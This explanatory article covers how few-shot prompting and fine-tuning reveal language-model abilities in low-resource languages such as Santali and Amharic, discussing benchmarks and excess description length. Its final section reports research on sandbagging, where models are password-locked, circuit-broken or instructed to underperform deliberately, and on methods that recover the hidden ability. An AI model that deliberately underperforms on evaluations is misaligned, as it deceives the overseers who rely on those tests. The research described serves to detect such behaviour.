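# Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning as ways to reveal what language models can do in low-resource languages

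## What are low-resource languages, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Much of that text is English. A model usually scores lower, sometimes much lower, on the same test in languages that make up little of its training text. In *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model sort short texts into seven topics. The model picked the right topic 83% of the time in English and 17% of the time in Santali, a language of eastern India with its own script. Naming the most common topic every time would have scored 25%. Larger models also have this gap. In *AfroBench*, Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 85 on seven tasks in English and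 66 on the same tasks in 14 African languages.

The model that scored 17% may be unable to read Santali, or it may have some ability that the test did not bring out. Li and colleagues found a small example of this problem with two other models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, which at first refused the task in Santali on the grounds that they did not recognise the language. Both answered after "without explanations" was added to the instruction. Gemma 2 then scored 33%, which suggests it had some ability that its refusals had obscured. Llama 3.2 scored 15%, about what blind guessing among seven topics would give, so it showed little ability under that prompt.

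Researchers use the term *elicitation* for any procedure meant to get a model to show an ability it already has. A *latent ability* is one that the model has but does not show under the test in use. The two procedures that dominate work on low-resource languages are few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further.

### What makes a language low-resource

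A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data, so it makes up little of a model's training data. Labelled data is text to which people have attached the right answers for some task. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource, as is the case with Luganda, a Bantu language of Uganda with about 11 million speakers.

Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted roughly 2,500 languages into six classes by available data in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, the best-known grading of this kind. They counted datasets in two large catalogues as labelled data and Wikipedia pages as unlabelled data. Class 5, the richest, has seven languages, including English. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, which have practically no data of either kind.

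Most developers do not publish full lists of the languages in their training data, so open collections of web text have to serve as a guide. Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies many of these collections, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in languages other than English, the largest language is Russian, with about 589 billion words. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* puts the English text in the companion collection at about 11.5 trillion words, roughly twenty times as much. Ojo and colleagues cite figures of over 2.4 gigabytes of web text for Swahili and 5 megabytes, or roughly ten novels, for Wolof, which has the least of their 14 African languages.

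A language's share of the web is harder to measure than these figures suggest. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that Marathi, a major language of western India, accounts for 0.58% of all web pages but only 0.14% of pages on a list of popular sites. The corresponding estimates for English are 20% and 22%.

The label "low-resource" therefore covers very different situations. In *SIB-200*, Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the topic test that Li's team later used, and ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on it in 205 languages and dialects. Those scores are now out of date, but they still show how widely results vary between languages. The table also shows whether each language was in the training text of XLM-R, an older model trained on about 100 languages.

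| Language | Script | Resource class | In XLM-R's training text | GPT-4 accuracy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 5 | yes | 76.6% |
| Marathi | Devanagari | 2 | yes | 72.8% |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 2 | yes | 58.8% |
| Luganda | Latin | none given | no | 29.6% |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | 1 | no | 0% |

Marathi and Amharic are in the same class, but their scores differ by 14 points. Marathi probably benefits from sharing a script with Hindi, a related language with far more text, while Amharic has no such neighbour. Santali also has a rare script, which many models can process only as strings of raw bytes. Even so, its score of zero is odd, because a model that picked topics at random would get about one in seven right. The score suggests that GPT-4 hardly ever produced a usable answer.

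### One test item, three ways to use it

Take a sentence from the topic test which explains that the heart pumps blood around the body. The test has the same sentence in every language, and the model must assign it one of seven topics. Here is a *zero-shot prompt* for the Amharic version, with an instruction and the question but no worked examples:

> Name the topic of this Amharic text. The choices are entertainment, geography, health, politics, science/technology, sports and travel.
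> Text: [the heart sentence, in Amharic]
> Topic:

A *few-shot prompt* adds a few worked examples before the question:

> Name the topic of this Amharic text. The choices are entertainment, geography, health, politics, science/technology, sports and travel.
> Text: [a sentence about a vaccine, in Amharic]
> Topic: health
> Text: [a sentence about a football final, in Amharic]
> Topic: sports
> Text: [the heart sentence, in Amharic]
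> Topic:

In *task fine-tuning* the sentence becomes training material, paired with its answer:

> Input: [the zero-shot prompt above]
> Desired output: health

A sentence used this way cannot also be a test question, so benchmarks keep the two sets separate. The topic test has 701 sentences per language for training, 99 for choosing settings and 204 for the final score.

The heart sentence shows that worked examples can help in more than one way. When Adelani's team had four people label it in English, two chose science and two chose health, and the lead annotator had to settle the tie. A model could understand the sentence perfectly and still give the "wrong" answer. Examples in the prompt show how the annotators chose between topics, but they also contain some Amharic. When the score goes up, it is not obvious which of these helped.

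The prompt's wording also affects performance. The 2023 prompt asked a single yes-or-no question, whether the text was news about a list of subjects. Li's team replaced it with a direct question and seven named options because this did better on the sentences set aside for choosing settings.

### What changes inside the model

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. If θ stands for the weights, x for the question and y for a possible answer, then under a zero-shot prompt the model computes p(y | x; θ), the probability of each answer given the question. Under a few-shot prompt it computes p(y | examples, x; θ). The examples lengthen the input but leave θ unchanged. Researchers also call few-shot prompting *in-context learning*, though the model retains nothing once the prompt is gone. Prompting with hundreds or thousands of examples, which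 is possible only if the model accepts a prompt that long, is called *many-shot prompting*.

Fine-tuning changes θ itself. The model reads the training prompt and assigns some probability to the desired answer. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability: if the model gives "health" a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.3, and at 0.9 it is 0.1. The training program works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves it a small step that way:

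θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where L is the loss, ∇L its slope with respect to the weights, and η the size of the step. Li and colleagues did this in batches of four sentences, for at most ten passes through the training set, and stopped early when the loss on the 99 held-back sentences ceased to improve. The finished model then gets the plain zero-shot prompt. Whatever it gained from the examples is now in the weights.

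A few-shot score therefore measures how the original model performs with a better prompt, while a fine-tuned score measures a model that further training has changed. The fine-tuned score alone doesn't show whether that training revealed an ability the model already had or added a new one.

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power and memory. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* changes or adds only a small set of numbers. One such method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

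IA3 trains even fewer parameters. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns multipliers that strengthen some of the model's internal signals and weaken others in the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Li's team tried both methods in preliminary runs and chose IA3 because it was more effective and efficient, so their fine-tuning results come from IA3.

Some methods use English instead. A *translation aid* is an English translation of words or sentences, placed in the prompt to help the model read the target language. In *translate-test*, a separate system translates the question into English, the model answers in English, and the system translates the answer back. A good translate-test score is useful to someone who needs answers, but it is a poor measure of how well the model understands Amharic, because the model may never see any Amharic text.

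### Two procedures with one name

Studies use the word "fine-tuning" for two things. Task fine-tuning, as above, trains a model on labelled examples of the tested task. *Language-adaptive training* uses general text in the target language, or instructions translated into it, and includes no examples of the tested task. Readers who miss the difference will think the studies contradict each other.

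Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, compared few-shot prompting and translate-test with three forms of language-adaptive training in Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese and Thai. The first form continued the model's original training on text in the target language. The second did the same after giving the model a new vocabulary for that language, and the third trained it on machine-translated instructions. Toukmaji and Flanigan then gave every trained model a few-shot prompt, so the comparison was between prompting a model before and after extra training. Models without the extra training did better in nearly all cases. The researchers stress that they did no task-specific fine-tuning, so their result is not evidence against it.

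Task fine-tuning, by contrast, often outperforms prompting. In Li and colleagues' study, IA3 beat the best prompting method by 8 to 13 points on average, depending on the model, excluding languages that the three models barely represented. Ojo and colleagues found that fine-tuned systems beat the best prompted model by about 11.5 points, but those systems were specialist models much smaller than GPT-4o. The margin is therefore useful for choosing a tool, but it is little evidence of what GPT-4o itself could do after training.

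Researchers can also apply the two procedures in sequence. Adelani's team task-fine-tuned two models on the topic test: XLM-R and a version of it already adapted to 17 African languages. The adapted version averaged 68.4% over the African languages in the test, against 59.2% for the original. The team calls the adaptation step "multilingual adaptive fine-tuning", so "fine-tuning" can refer to either step.

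The starting model also matters. A *base model* has only learned to continue text, while a *post-trained model* is trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. Toukmaji and Flanigan used base models, and Li's team used post-trained ones, which produce refusals like those in Santali.

### The benchmarks and their scores

Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence on these methods.

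| Benchmark | What the model must do | Usual score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 | Assign a sentence to one of seven topics, in 205 languages and dialects | Accuracy | 14% |
| Belebele | Read a passage and answer a four-choice question, in 122 languages | Accuracy | 25% |
| MasakhaNER | Find the names of people, places and organisations in African-language text | F1 | none fixed |
| AfriMMLU | Answer four-choice exam questions, translated by people into African languages | Accuracy | 25% |
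| FLORES+ | Translate sentences; the maintained successor to the FLORES-200 collection | chrF++ | none fixed |
| MultiBLiMP | Prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one | Accuracy | 50% |

SIB-200 and Belebele both use text from FLORES-200, which professional translators produced from English originals. Agreement between their results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests.

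*Accuracy* is the share of questions answered correctly. It should be compared with the *chance level*, the score that guessing would give. A score of 40% is well above chance when there are seven topics to choose from, but below chance when there are only two options. When some answers are more common than others, accuracy should also be compared with the score from always giving the most common one. In SIB-200, 51 of the 204 test sentences are about science and technology, so a program that always gave that answer would score 25%. DeepSeek scored lower than this in Santali.

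Accuracy works badly for finding names, because most words are not names and a model that marked nothing would look excellent. *F1* deals with this by combining precision (the share of the marked names that are right) and recall (the share of the real names that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text has ten names, and a model marks eight names, six of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by marking everything.

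A sentence can have more than one correct translation. *chrF++* scores a model's translation from 0 to 100 by how much its words and short runs of characters overlap with those of a human reference translation. Counting characters gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending, which matters in languages that express a lot of grammar through word endings. Because chrF++ measures overlap rather than meaning, a fluent translation in different words can lose points, and a bad one can gain some from names and shared spellings. Ojo and colleagues call chrF++ a compromise because newer metrics that use a trained model to compare translations are promising but do not cover many of the African languages in their study.

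## When does a higher score show hidden ability, and when has the model been taught?

Suppose a model scores 40% on the Amharic topic test with a plain prompt, and 70% with a better prompt or after a round of training. The score of 40% understated what the model could do if the change revealed an ability it already had, but was about right if the change taught it something new.

### Exhibiting an ability and possessing it

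In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether fine-tuning recovers abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden, so they needed to define what it means for a model to have an ability it does not show. They say a model *exhibits* an ability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the ability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability.

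Their example is translating single words from French to English. It is reasonable for a prompt to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not for it to include a French–English dictionary, because even a model that can't translate French could look the words up.

One good result under a reasonable prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but bad results cannot rule the ability out, because an untried prompt might work better. Gemma 2's refusals in Santali would have looked like a total lack of ability if Li and colleagues had not reworded the instruction. A low score in a low-resource language is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent, especially if the researchers tried only one prompt.

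Greenblatt and colleagues present their account as informal, and a lot depends on what counts as a "reasonable" prompt. That depends in turn on which ability the test is meant to measure. A dictionary in the prompt ruins a test of French vocabulary, but it is fair in a test of whether the model can translate using a dictionary.

### A Santali prompt with a glossary

Li and colleagues tried the dictionary case in a real experiment. Their prompt gave a Santali sentence, followed by an English meaning for every word in it. For most languages they made these glossaries with NLLB, a machine translation system, but in Santali NLLB kept repeating the same word. They instead used fast_align, a program that matches words across languages by comparing sentences with their translations. They ran it on sentences from the topic test itself, which has an English version of every item.

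Scores rose sharply with this glossary, but the prompt fails the dictionary test, at least as a measure of whether a model can read Santali. The model could ignore the Santali and work out the topic from the English words, often from just one or two of them. Li's team also tried giving the English words alone, in their Santali order. Llama 3.2 did consistently better that way than with the full glossary, so the Santali text seems to have hindered it, but the other two models did worse. The fast_align glossaries may also leak the reference English translation into the prompt. The researchers pointed this out and excluded those results when they compared methods.

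Li and colleagues say they aim to teach languages to models through the prompt, and a glossary is a sensible way to do that. But it cannot show how much Santali the model knew beforehand.

A single Santali sentence with its English translation, and no topic attached, is harder to classify. Li's team used a search formula to pick a sentence that shared words with the question, so the pair acts as a small dictionary for some of the words the model needs. Randomly chosen pairs helped less and sometimes lowered the score. This suggests that the models were using the shared words rather than Santali they already knew, though a related sentence also hints at the topic.

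### What worked examples can teach

A model might learn from the pairs of sentences and answers in an ordinary few-shot prompt in Amharic. Such a prompt still looks like a much more reasonable test of hidden ability than a glossary does, because it contains no English translations.

Early evidence suggested that models hardly used the correct answers in few-shot prompts. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced those answers with random ones and found that performance fell only slightly. Most of the benefit came from showing the model what the inputs looked like and which answers were allowed. With the right format, either of these alone could preserve up to 95% of the gain. Min and colleagues inferred that few-shot prompting may not work on a task unless the model has already captured the link between inputs and answers, which would mean that examples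 mostly reveal existing ability.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that this holds for small models but not for large ones. They separated *task recognition*, in which the examples tell the model which familiar task it faces, from *task learning*, in which the model picks up a new link between inputs and answers. They used three kinds of prompt. Applied to the topic test, these would look like this:

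| Prompt | A sentence about a vaccine | A sentence about a football final | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | health | sports | recognition and learning |
| Random answers | travel | politics | recognition only |
| Abstract answers, no instruction | 4 | 2 | learning only |

In the abstract version the numbers stand consistently for topics, but the model can only find out which is which from the examples.

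Pan and colleagues ran these prompts on 16 classification datasets with three families of models, the largest being the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With random answers, even the smallest GPT-3 (350 million parameters) beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples. Larger models and longer prompts scored little better. With abstract answers, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but large models improved steadily as examples were added. The largest GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to match the score it got with correct answers. Large models can therefore learn from a prompt, and they learn more when it contains more examples.

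The models learned fairly little in these experiments. A model that can already tell a happy review from an angry one only has to work out that 0 means happy, which is much easier than learning Amharic. Pan's team acknowledge that learning such a code could count as an advanced form of recognition. The effect was also weaker on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The random-answer prompt is an easy control to run in work on low-resource languages. If an Amharic prompt helps just as much after someone shuffles the topic labels, the examples did not teach the model which sentences go with which topics. If the gain disappears, the correct pairings mattered, though the model may have learned only the annotators' habits from them rather than any Amharic.

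### Fine-tuning on a thousand sentences

The dictionary test does not settle whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues define having an ability in terms of prompts, and they note that this definition leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. They also accept that very large training runs teach models new things.

Task fine-tuning on 1,000 Amharic sentences falls somewhere between revealing ability and teaching it. At 20 words a sentence, the model sees 20,000 words of Amharic, with each sentence labeled by topic. A program with no prior ability in Amharic could learn from this that certain strings of letters go with sports. But a model that already reads Amharic well might need only the first few sentences to identify the task, and gain nothing from the rest. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how much the model learned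 from the examples.

### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure this in bits. *Excess description length* (EDL) is the amount of generalisable information a model takes in during training, meaning information that also improves its predictions on new examples.

The loss on each answer, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one quarter gives 2 bits. A model that guesses blindly among seven topics gives each a probability of one seventh, for a loss of about 2.8 bits.

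The loss is also the length of a message. Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Both have the training sentences, but only Alice has their topics, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She encodes the first topic using the model's prediction, so a topic the model rates as likely takes few bits and an unlikely one takes many. Both then train their copies on that sentence and its topic. The copies stay identical, and their next prediction is usually a little better, so the next topic tends to take fewer bits. By the end, the number of bits Alice has sent equals the sum of the losses, each measured before the model trained on that topic. Bob can then train on the data again as often as he likes without Alice sending anything more.

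Some of those bits did not improve the model. Even the finished model will be unsure about some sentences, and its average loss on held-out test sentences measures how unsure it still is. The formula subtracts this loss once for every training example:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label before the model trains on it, ℓ₂ is the same for the second label, and so on. The number of training examples is n, and L_test is the finished model's average test loss.

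We can check the subtraction by imagining that the topics are random. Alice then needs about 2.8 bits for every label, and the finished model still has a loss of about 2.8 bits on every new sentence. The difference is zero, however long the training went on, because there was nothing to learn that would carry over to new sentences.

Now take a model, call it A, that trains on four Amharic sentences and finishes with a test loss of 0.3 bits:

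| Training sentence | Loss before the update | Final test loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Model A starts by guessing at random. After one sentence it gives the right topic a probability of about 66%, and after two sentences about 81%, its highest. Its EDL is 2.8 bits, which is too little information to teach a model to read Amharic, so Model A probably had that ability already.

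Model B reaches the same test loss of 0.3 bits, but only after training on 1,000 sentences. Its loss on those sentences, measured before each update, averages 1.1 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × 1.1 − 1,000 × 0.3, or 800 bits. This is nearly 300 times as much information as Model A took in to reach the same loss, which suggests that the training taught Model B a good deal.

Donoway and colleagues give an example that helps explain how one label can help model A so much. A learner is considering eight possible rules for a task, and only one of them predicts the label it is about to see. That label takes 3 bits to encode and rules out the other seven rules. If the learner can already follow the remaining rule, it can now answer every later question. A model that reads Amharic might be in this position if it is unsure whether to reply with a topic, a translation or a summary.

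A and B have similar averages, with A taking in 0.7 bits per training example and B taking in 0.8. They differ in how this figure changes with more data. If A went on to train on 1,000 sentences at a steady loss of 0.3 bits, it would still have taken in 2.8 bits in total, or about 0.003 per example. Donoway and colleagues treat such a steady fall as a sign of elicitation. In teaching, EDL per example can rise at first because the model has to learn many separate pieces before it does well on new questions.

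They model this case as a collector trying to complete a set. There are K pieces to learn, each training example shows one piece at random, and knowing a piece lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. With u = n/K, this gives approximately:

EDL / n = Δ × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)] / u

The figure starts near zero, peaks when n is about 1.8 times K, and then falls as more examples repeat information the model already has. If the pieces were 300 Amharic words that indicate a topic, the peak would come at around 540 examples. Real sentences contain many words and the model has other clues, so this only illustrates the shape of the curve.

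### Why learning the answer format looks like progress

Scores often jump at the very beginning of both prompting and fine-tuning, and much of that jump can come from the model learning how to answer. Without understanding any Santali, GPT-4 could have raised its score of 0% on the Santali topic test to 14% by naming topics at random, or to 25% by always naming the most common one.

The same thing can distort EDL. Suppose the desired output is "The topic is health". The first three words are the same in every answer, so the model learns them quickly and its loss drops. Only the last word depends on the Amharic. Donoway and colleagues show that EDL per example can fall after this early drop in loss, then rise again as the model begins to learn the task itself. A researcher with a small training set might see only the fall and mistake teaching for elicitation.

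One recommendation is to measure the loss only on the words that carry the answer. Another option is to teach the format with clear instructions or a few worked examples before starting to measure.

Learning a task can reasonably include adapting to its format and its range of answers, as Min and colleagues point out. An improvement in format therefore counts towards whether the model has become more useful. If we are asking whether it can read Amharic, the improvement isn't evidence that the model has learned more of the language, although it may reveal Amharic it already knew.

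### How little training elicitation needs

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used EDL to compare eliciting an ability with teaching one. Its experiments covered several families of models and tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information when eliciting an ability than when teaching one. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance.

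To compare elicitation with teaching, researchers need an independent way of knowing which cases are elicitation. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that provides one by controlling what the model knows. They first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured how much information a related task required. The earlier training cut that amount by a factor of 10 to 100, and the task's EDL pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation.

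An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), counted trained parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased, and this held across model sizes and types of task. For comparison, even a small LoRA correction to a single large matrix has about 65,000 parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) goes further with TinyLoRA, a LoRA variant that can train as few as one parameter.

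Changing only a few parameters can teach a model very little, because they cannot store much information. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold 400 bytes, or a few lines of text. If a model did well in Amharic after a change that small, it must have known most of what it needed already. This argument weakens as the number of changed parameters grows. Ten thousand parameters hold 40 kilobytes, enough for a glossary of about 2,000 words, so a 95% recovery at that size would not rule out that the model had learned some vocabulary.

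Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put prompts, training data and trained parameters on a single scale. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a chosen score:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on task T

As before, θ stands for the model's weights. The program P can contain a prompt, a set of trained parameters, or compressed examples with the code to train on them. The dictionary test becomes a matter of degree because P can vary in length, from a very short request to imitate a professional translator to a long dictionary.

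Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models on mathematics, instruction following and machine translation. A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Models that had only been pretrained could also score well, but they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while post-trained models reached the same scores with far shorter ones. By this measure, post-training makes existing abilities much easier to bring out, so a base model and a post-trained model could be equally capable in Amharic and still need very different amounts of help to show it.

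The researchers decline to name a length at which an adaptation stops being superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. It is also impossible to compute the shortest program. Researchers can only look for short ones, and if they find only a long one, they may just not have searched well. Greenblatt and colleagues found the same difficulty with prompts. Success can show that an ability was easy to elicit, but failure does not show that the model lacked it.

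### Where the measurements can mislead

Even small choices in how a model is trained can change its EDL. Model A above updated after every sentence. Li's team trained in batches of four, so their model made all four predictions before each update. If Model A were trained this way and still finished with a test loss of 0.3 bits, its four losses would each be about 2.8 bits and its EDL would be 10 bits instead of 2.8.

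A slow learning rate could distort the result much more. Suppose A's loss fell in a straight line from 2.8 to 0.3 bits over 400 sentences. The excess would average 1.25 bits per sentence, giving an EDL of 500 bits, even though A started with the same knowledge of Amharic as before. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training procedure as meaningful, because some procedures extract information less efficiently, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. Even a fixed procedure may suit one language better than another.

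The model matters as well as the method. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, used a different measure, the smallest compressed size at which a LoRA adapter keeps 90% of what the model gained from fine-tuning. For the same mathematics data, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per adapter value, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics, needed 1.03, even though it had more of the relevant knowledge to begin with. The order of the three datasets they compared also changed from model to model. A figure in bits therefore applies to a dataset and a model together, and it would be a mistake to quote one as the number of bits needed to "learn Amharic" in general.

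A single training run probably often reveals some abilities and teaches others. *Bits That Count* describes EDL as identifying the "predominant" mechanism, which allows for both. For example, a model might have learned common Amharic words in pretraining but not rarer ones. The first few training sentences would get it to use the words it had already learned, and the rest would teach it new ones. We could not work out from an EDL of 300 bits how much of the final score came from each.

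EDL also doesn't show what the model learned. Donoway and colleagues say that it measures better prediction, whatever the reason. Model B's 800 bits might reflect some understanding of Amharic, or just a list of words that tend to appear in sentences about sport. The list would do nearly as well on a test where one or two words are often enough to determine the answer.

Pooling languages creates another problem because EDL weights an improvement by how often it applies. If Santali made up 1% of a multilingual test set, a rule that saved 1 bit on every Santali sentence would add only about 0.01 bits per example to the overall improvement. A large change in Santali could barely affect the pooled result, so EDL needs to be calculated separately for each language.

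No published study appears to have used EDL on a low-resource language. The main practical obstacle is that the calculation needs the model's probabilities during training, which developers of closed models often do not provide. With an open model, it would require little more than an ordinary fine-tuning run. For the Amharic topic test, researchers would add up the losses on the 701 training sentences during the first pass, then subtract 701 times the finished model's average loss on the 204 test sentences. Repeating this with smaller training sets would show whether EDL per example falls from the start or rises first. A run with shuffled topic labels should give a result near zero.

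They could also adapt the multiplication experiment by training one copy of the model further on general Amharic text before the topic test. If that copy needed, say, a tenth as many bits as the original, this would be good evidence that the original had been learning Amharic from the labelled sentences.

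## Which method recovers abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden?

Nobody knows how well a given model could do in Amharic, so there is nothing to check an elicited score against. Researchers can get round this by hiding an ability themselves. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then try to restore its performance without using the password. The score with the password serves as the ceiling, so they can calculate how much of the lost performance each method recovers:

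recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 70% with the password, a method that brings it to 60% has recovered 80% of the gap.

Most of this work comes from AI safety researchers, who worry about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Their models are useful here because researchers can test prompting and fine-tuning on an ability they know the model has.

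### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built *password-locked models* for four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions. Each model learned to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. On the coding task, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor code of Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion, so it would look like an ordinary weak model to anyone testing it without the password.

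The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without showing them the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution gives the model more information than a letter does and is harder to memorise. Measured by excess description length, a letter can supply at most about 2 bits to a model guessing among four options.

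The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the team used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their ceiling, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. On the code-explanation task, the locked model fell short even with good reference answers, probably because it could not imitate their style well. It came very close to the ceiling when fine-tuned on answers from the strong model it had originally learned to copy.

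Reinforcement learning is an alternative when good demonstrations are unavailable but someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. The model tries many answers and learns from the successful ones. This recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so almost never found a correct solution to learn from.

These locks may have been unusually easy to undo because the researchers added them to models that were already trained. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, although the total was still small.

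The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, reached a similar result in a contest between two of its teams. One team trained five models, some with hidden abilities and some as decoys, and the other tried to tell them apart. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the test restored full performance in every case, while *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the full paper, describes prompting as unreliable. But the same training also raised the scores of models that had no hidden abilities, so a higher score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model had hidden abilities, even when the training set is a single example.

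### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same models

Greenblatt and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with prompting, and they warn that their models are poorly suited to that comparison because they made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts. The model locked on MMLU, however, would have put few-shot prompting at a disadvantage, because they trained it to answer badly even after a correct worked example.

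*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (ICML 2025), compared the methods directly. It also tested *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, without changing the prompt or weights. Some of the models had only a password lock. Others also had *circuit-breaking*, extra training that pushes the model's internal state away from its normal course when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked on code.

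In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested the multiple-choice models from that study. They also tested four newer models that they had instructed to underperform, without changing their weights. The table gives accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt and after two kinds of fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 25%.

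| Model | How the ability was hidden | Five-shot prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | Password lock | 58% | 39% | 28% |
| Mistral instruct | Password lock | 51% | 21% | 18% |
| Mistral base | Lock and circuit-breaking | 27% | 55% | 58% |
| Mistral instruct | Lock and circuit-breaking | 28% | 34% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction | 73% | 57% | 64% |
| Mistral-24B | Instruction | 16% | 65% | 68% |
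| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction | 51% | 60% | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction | 20% | 74% | not reported |

Neither method is better in every case. Few-shot prompting did much better than fine-tuning on the plain password locks but worse on the circuit-broken versions, though only narrowly for Mistral instruct. Among the models told to underperform, few-shot prompting did better only on Qwen3-32B. It lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24% to 16%. On an easier science test with four-choice questions, the same model fell to 6% with worked examples. Scoring that far below the 25% expected from guessing is hard unless the model can identify many of the right answers and avoids them.

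The amount of training data explains part of this. For the four instructed models, fine-tuning used only four demonstrations, far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed on MMLU. Prompting looked clearly better for Qwen3-32B at that size, but the fine-tuning results had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. With sixteen demonstrations, the standard deviation fell to 2 points and average accuracy rose to 74%, about level with the few-shot prompt.

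Steering turns out to depend heavily on how it is done. Le and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations when it was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v. Earlier steering methods add a push along such a direction. Le's team instead set the model's position on it to the honest value, t:

h → h − (h·v)v + tv

Here h is the activation, a long list of numbers, and h·v is its current position along v. In a small Qwen model, accuracy hardly changed until that position was about 60% of the way from the locked value to the honest one, then rose sharply. A push that stopped short of that point would have seemed not to work at all.

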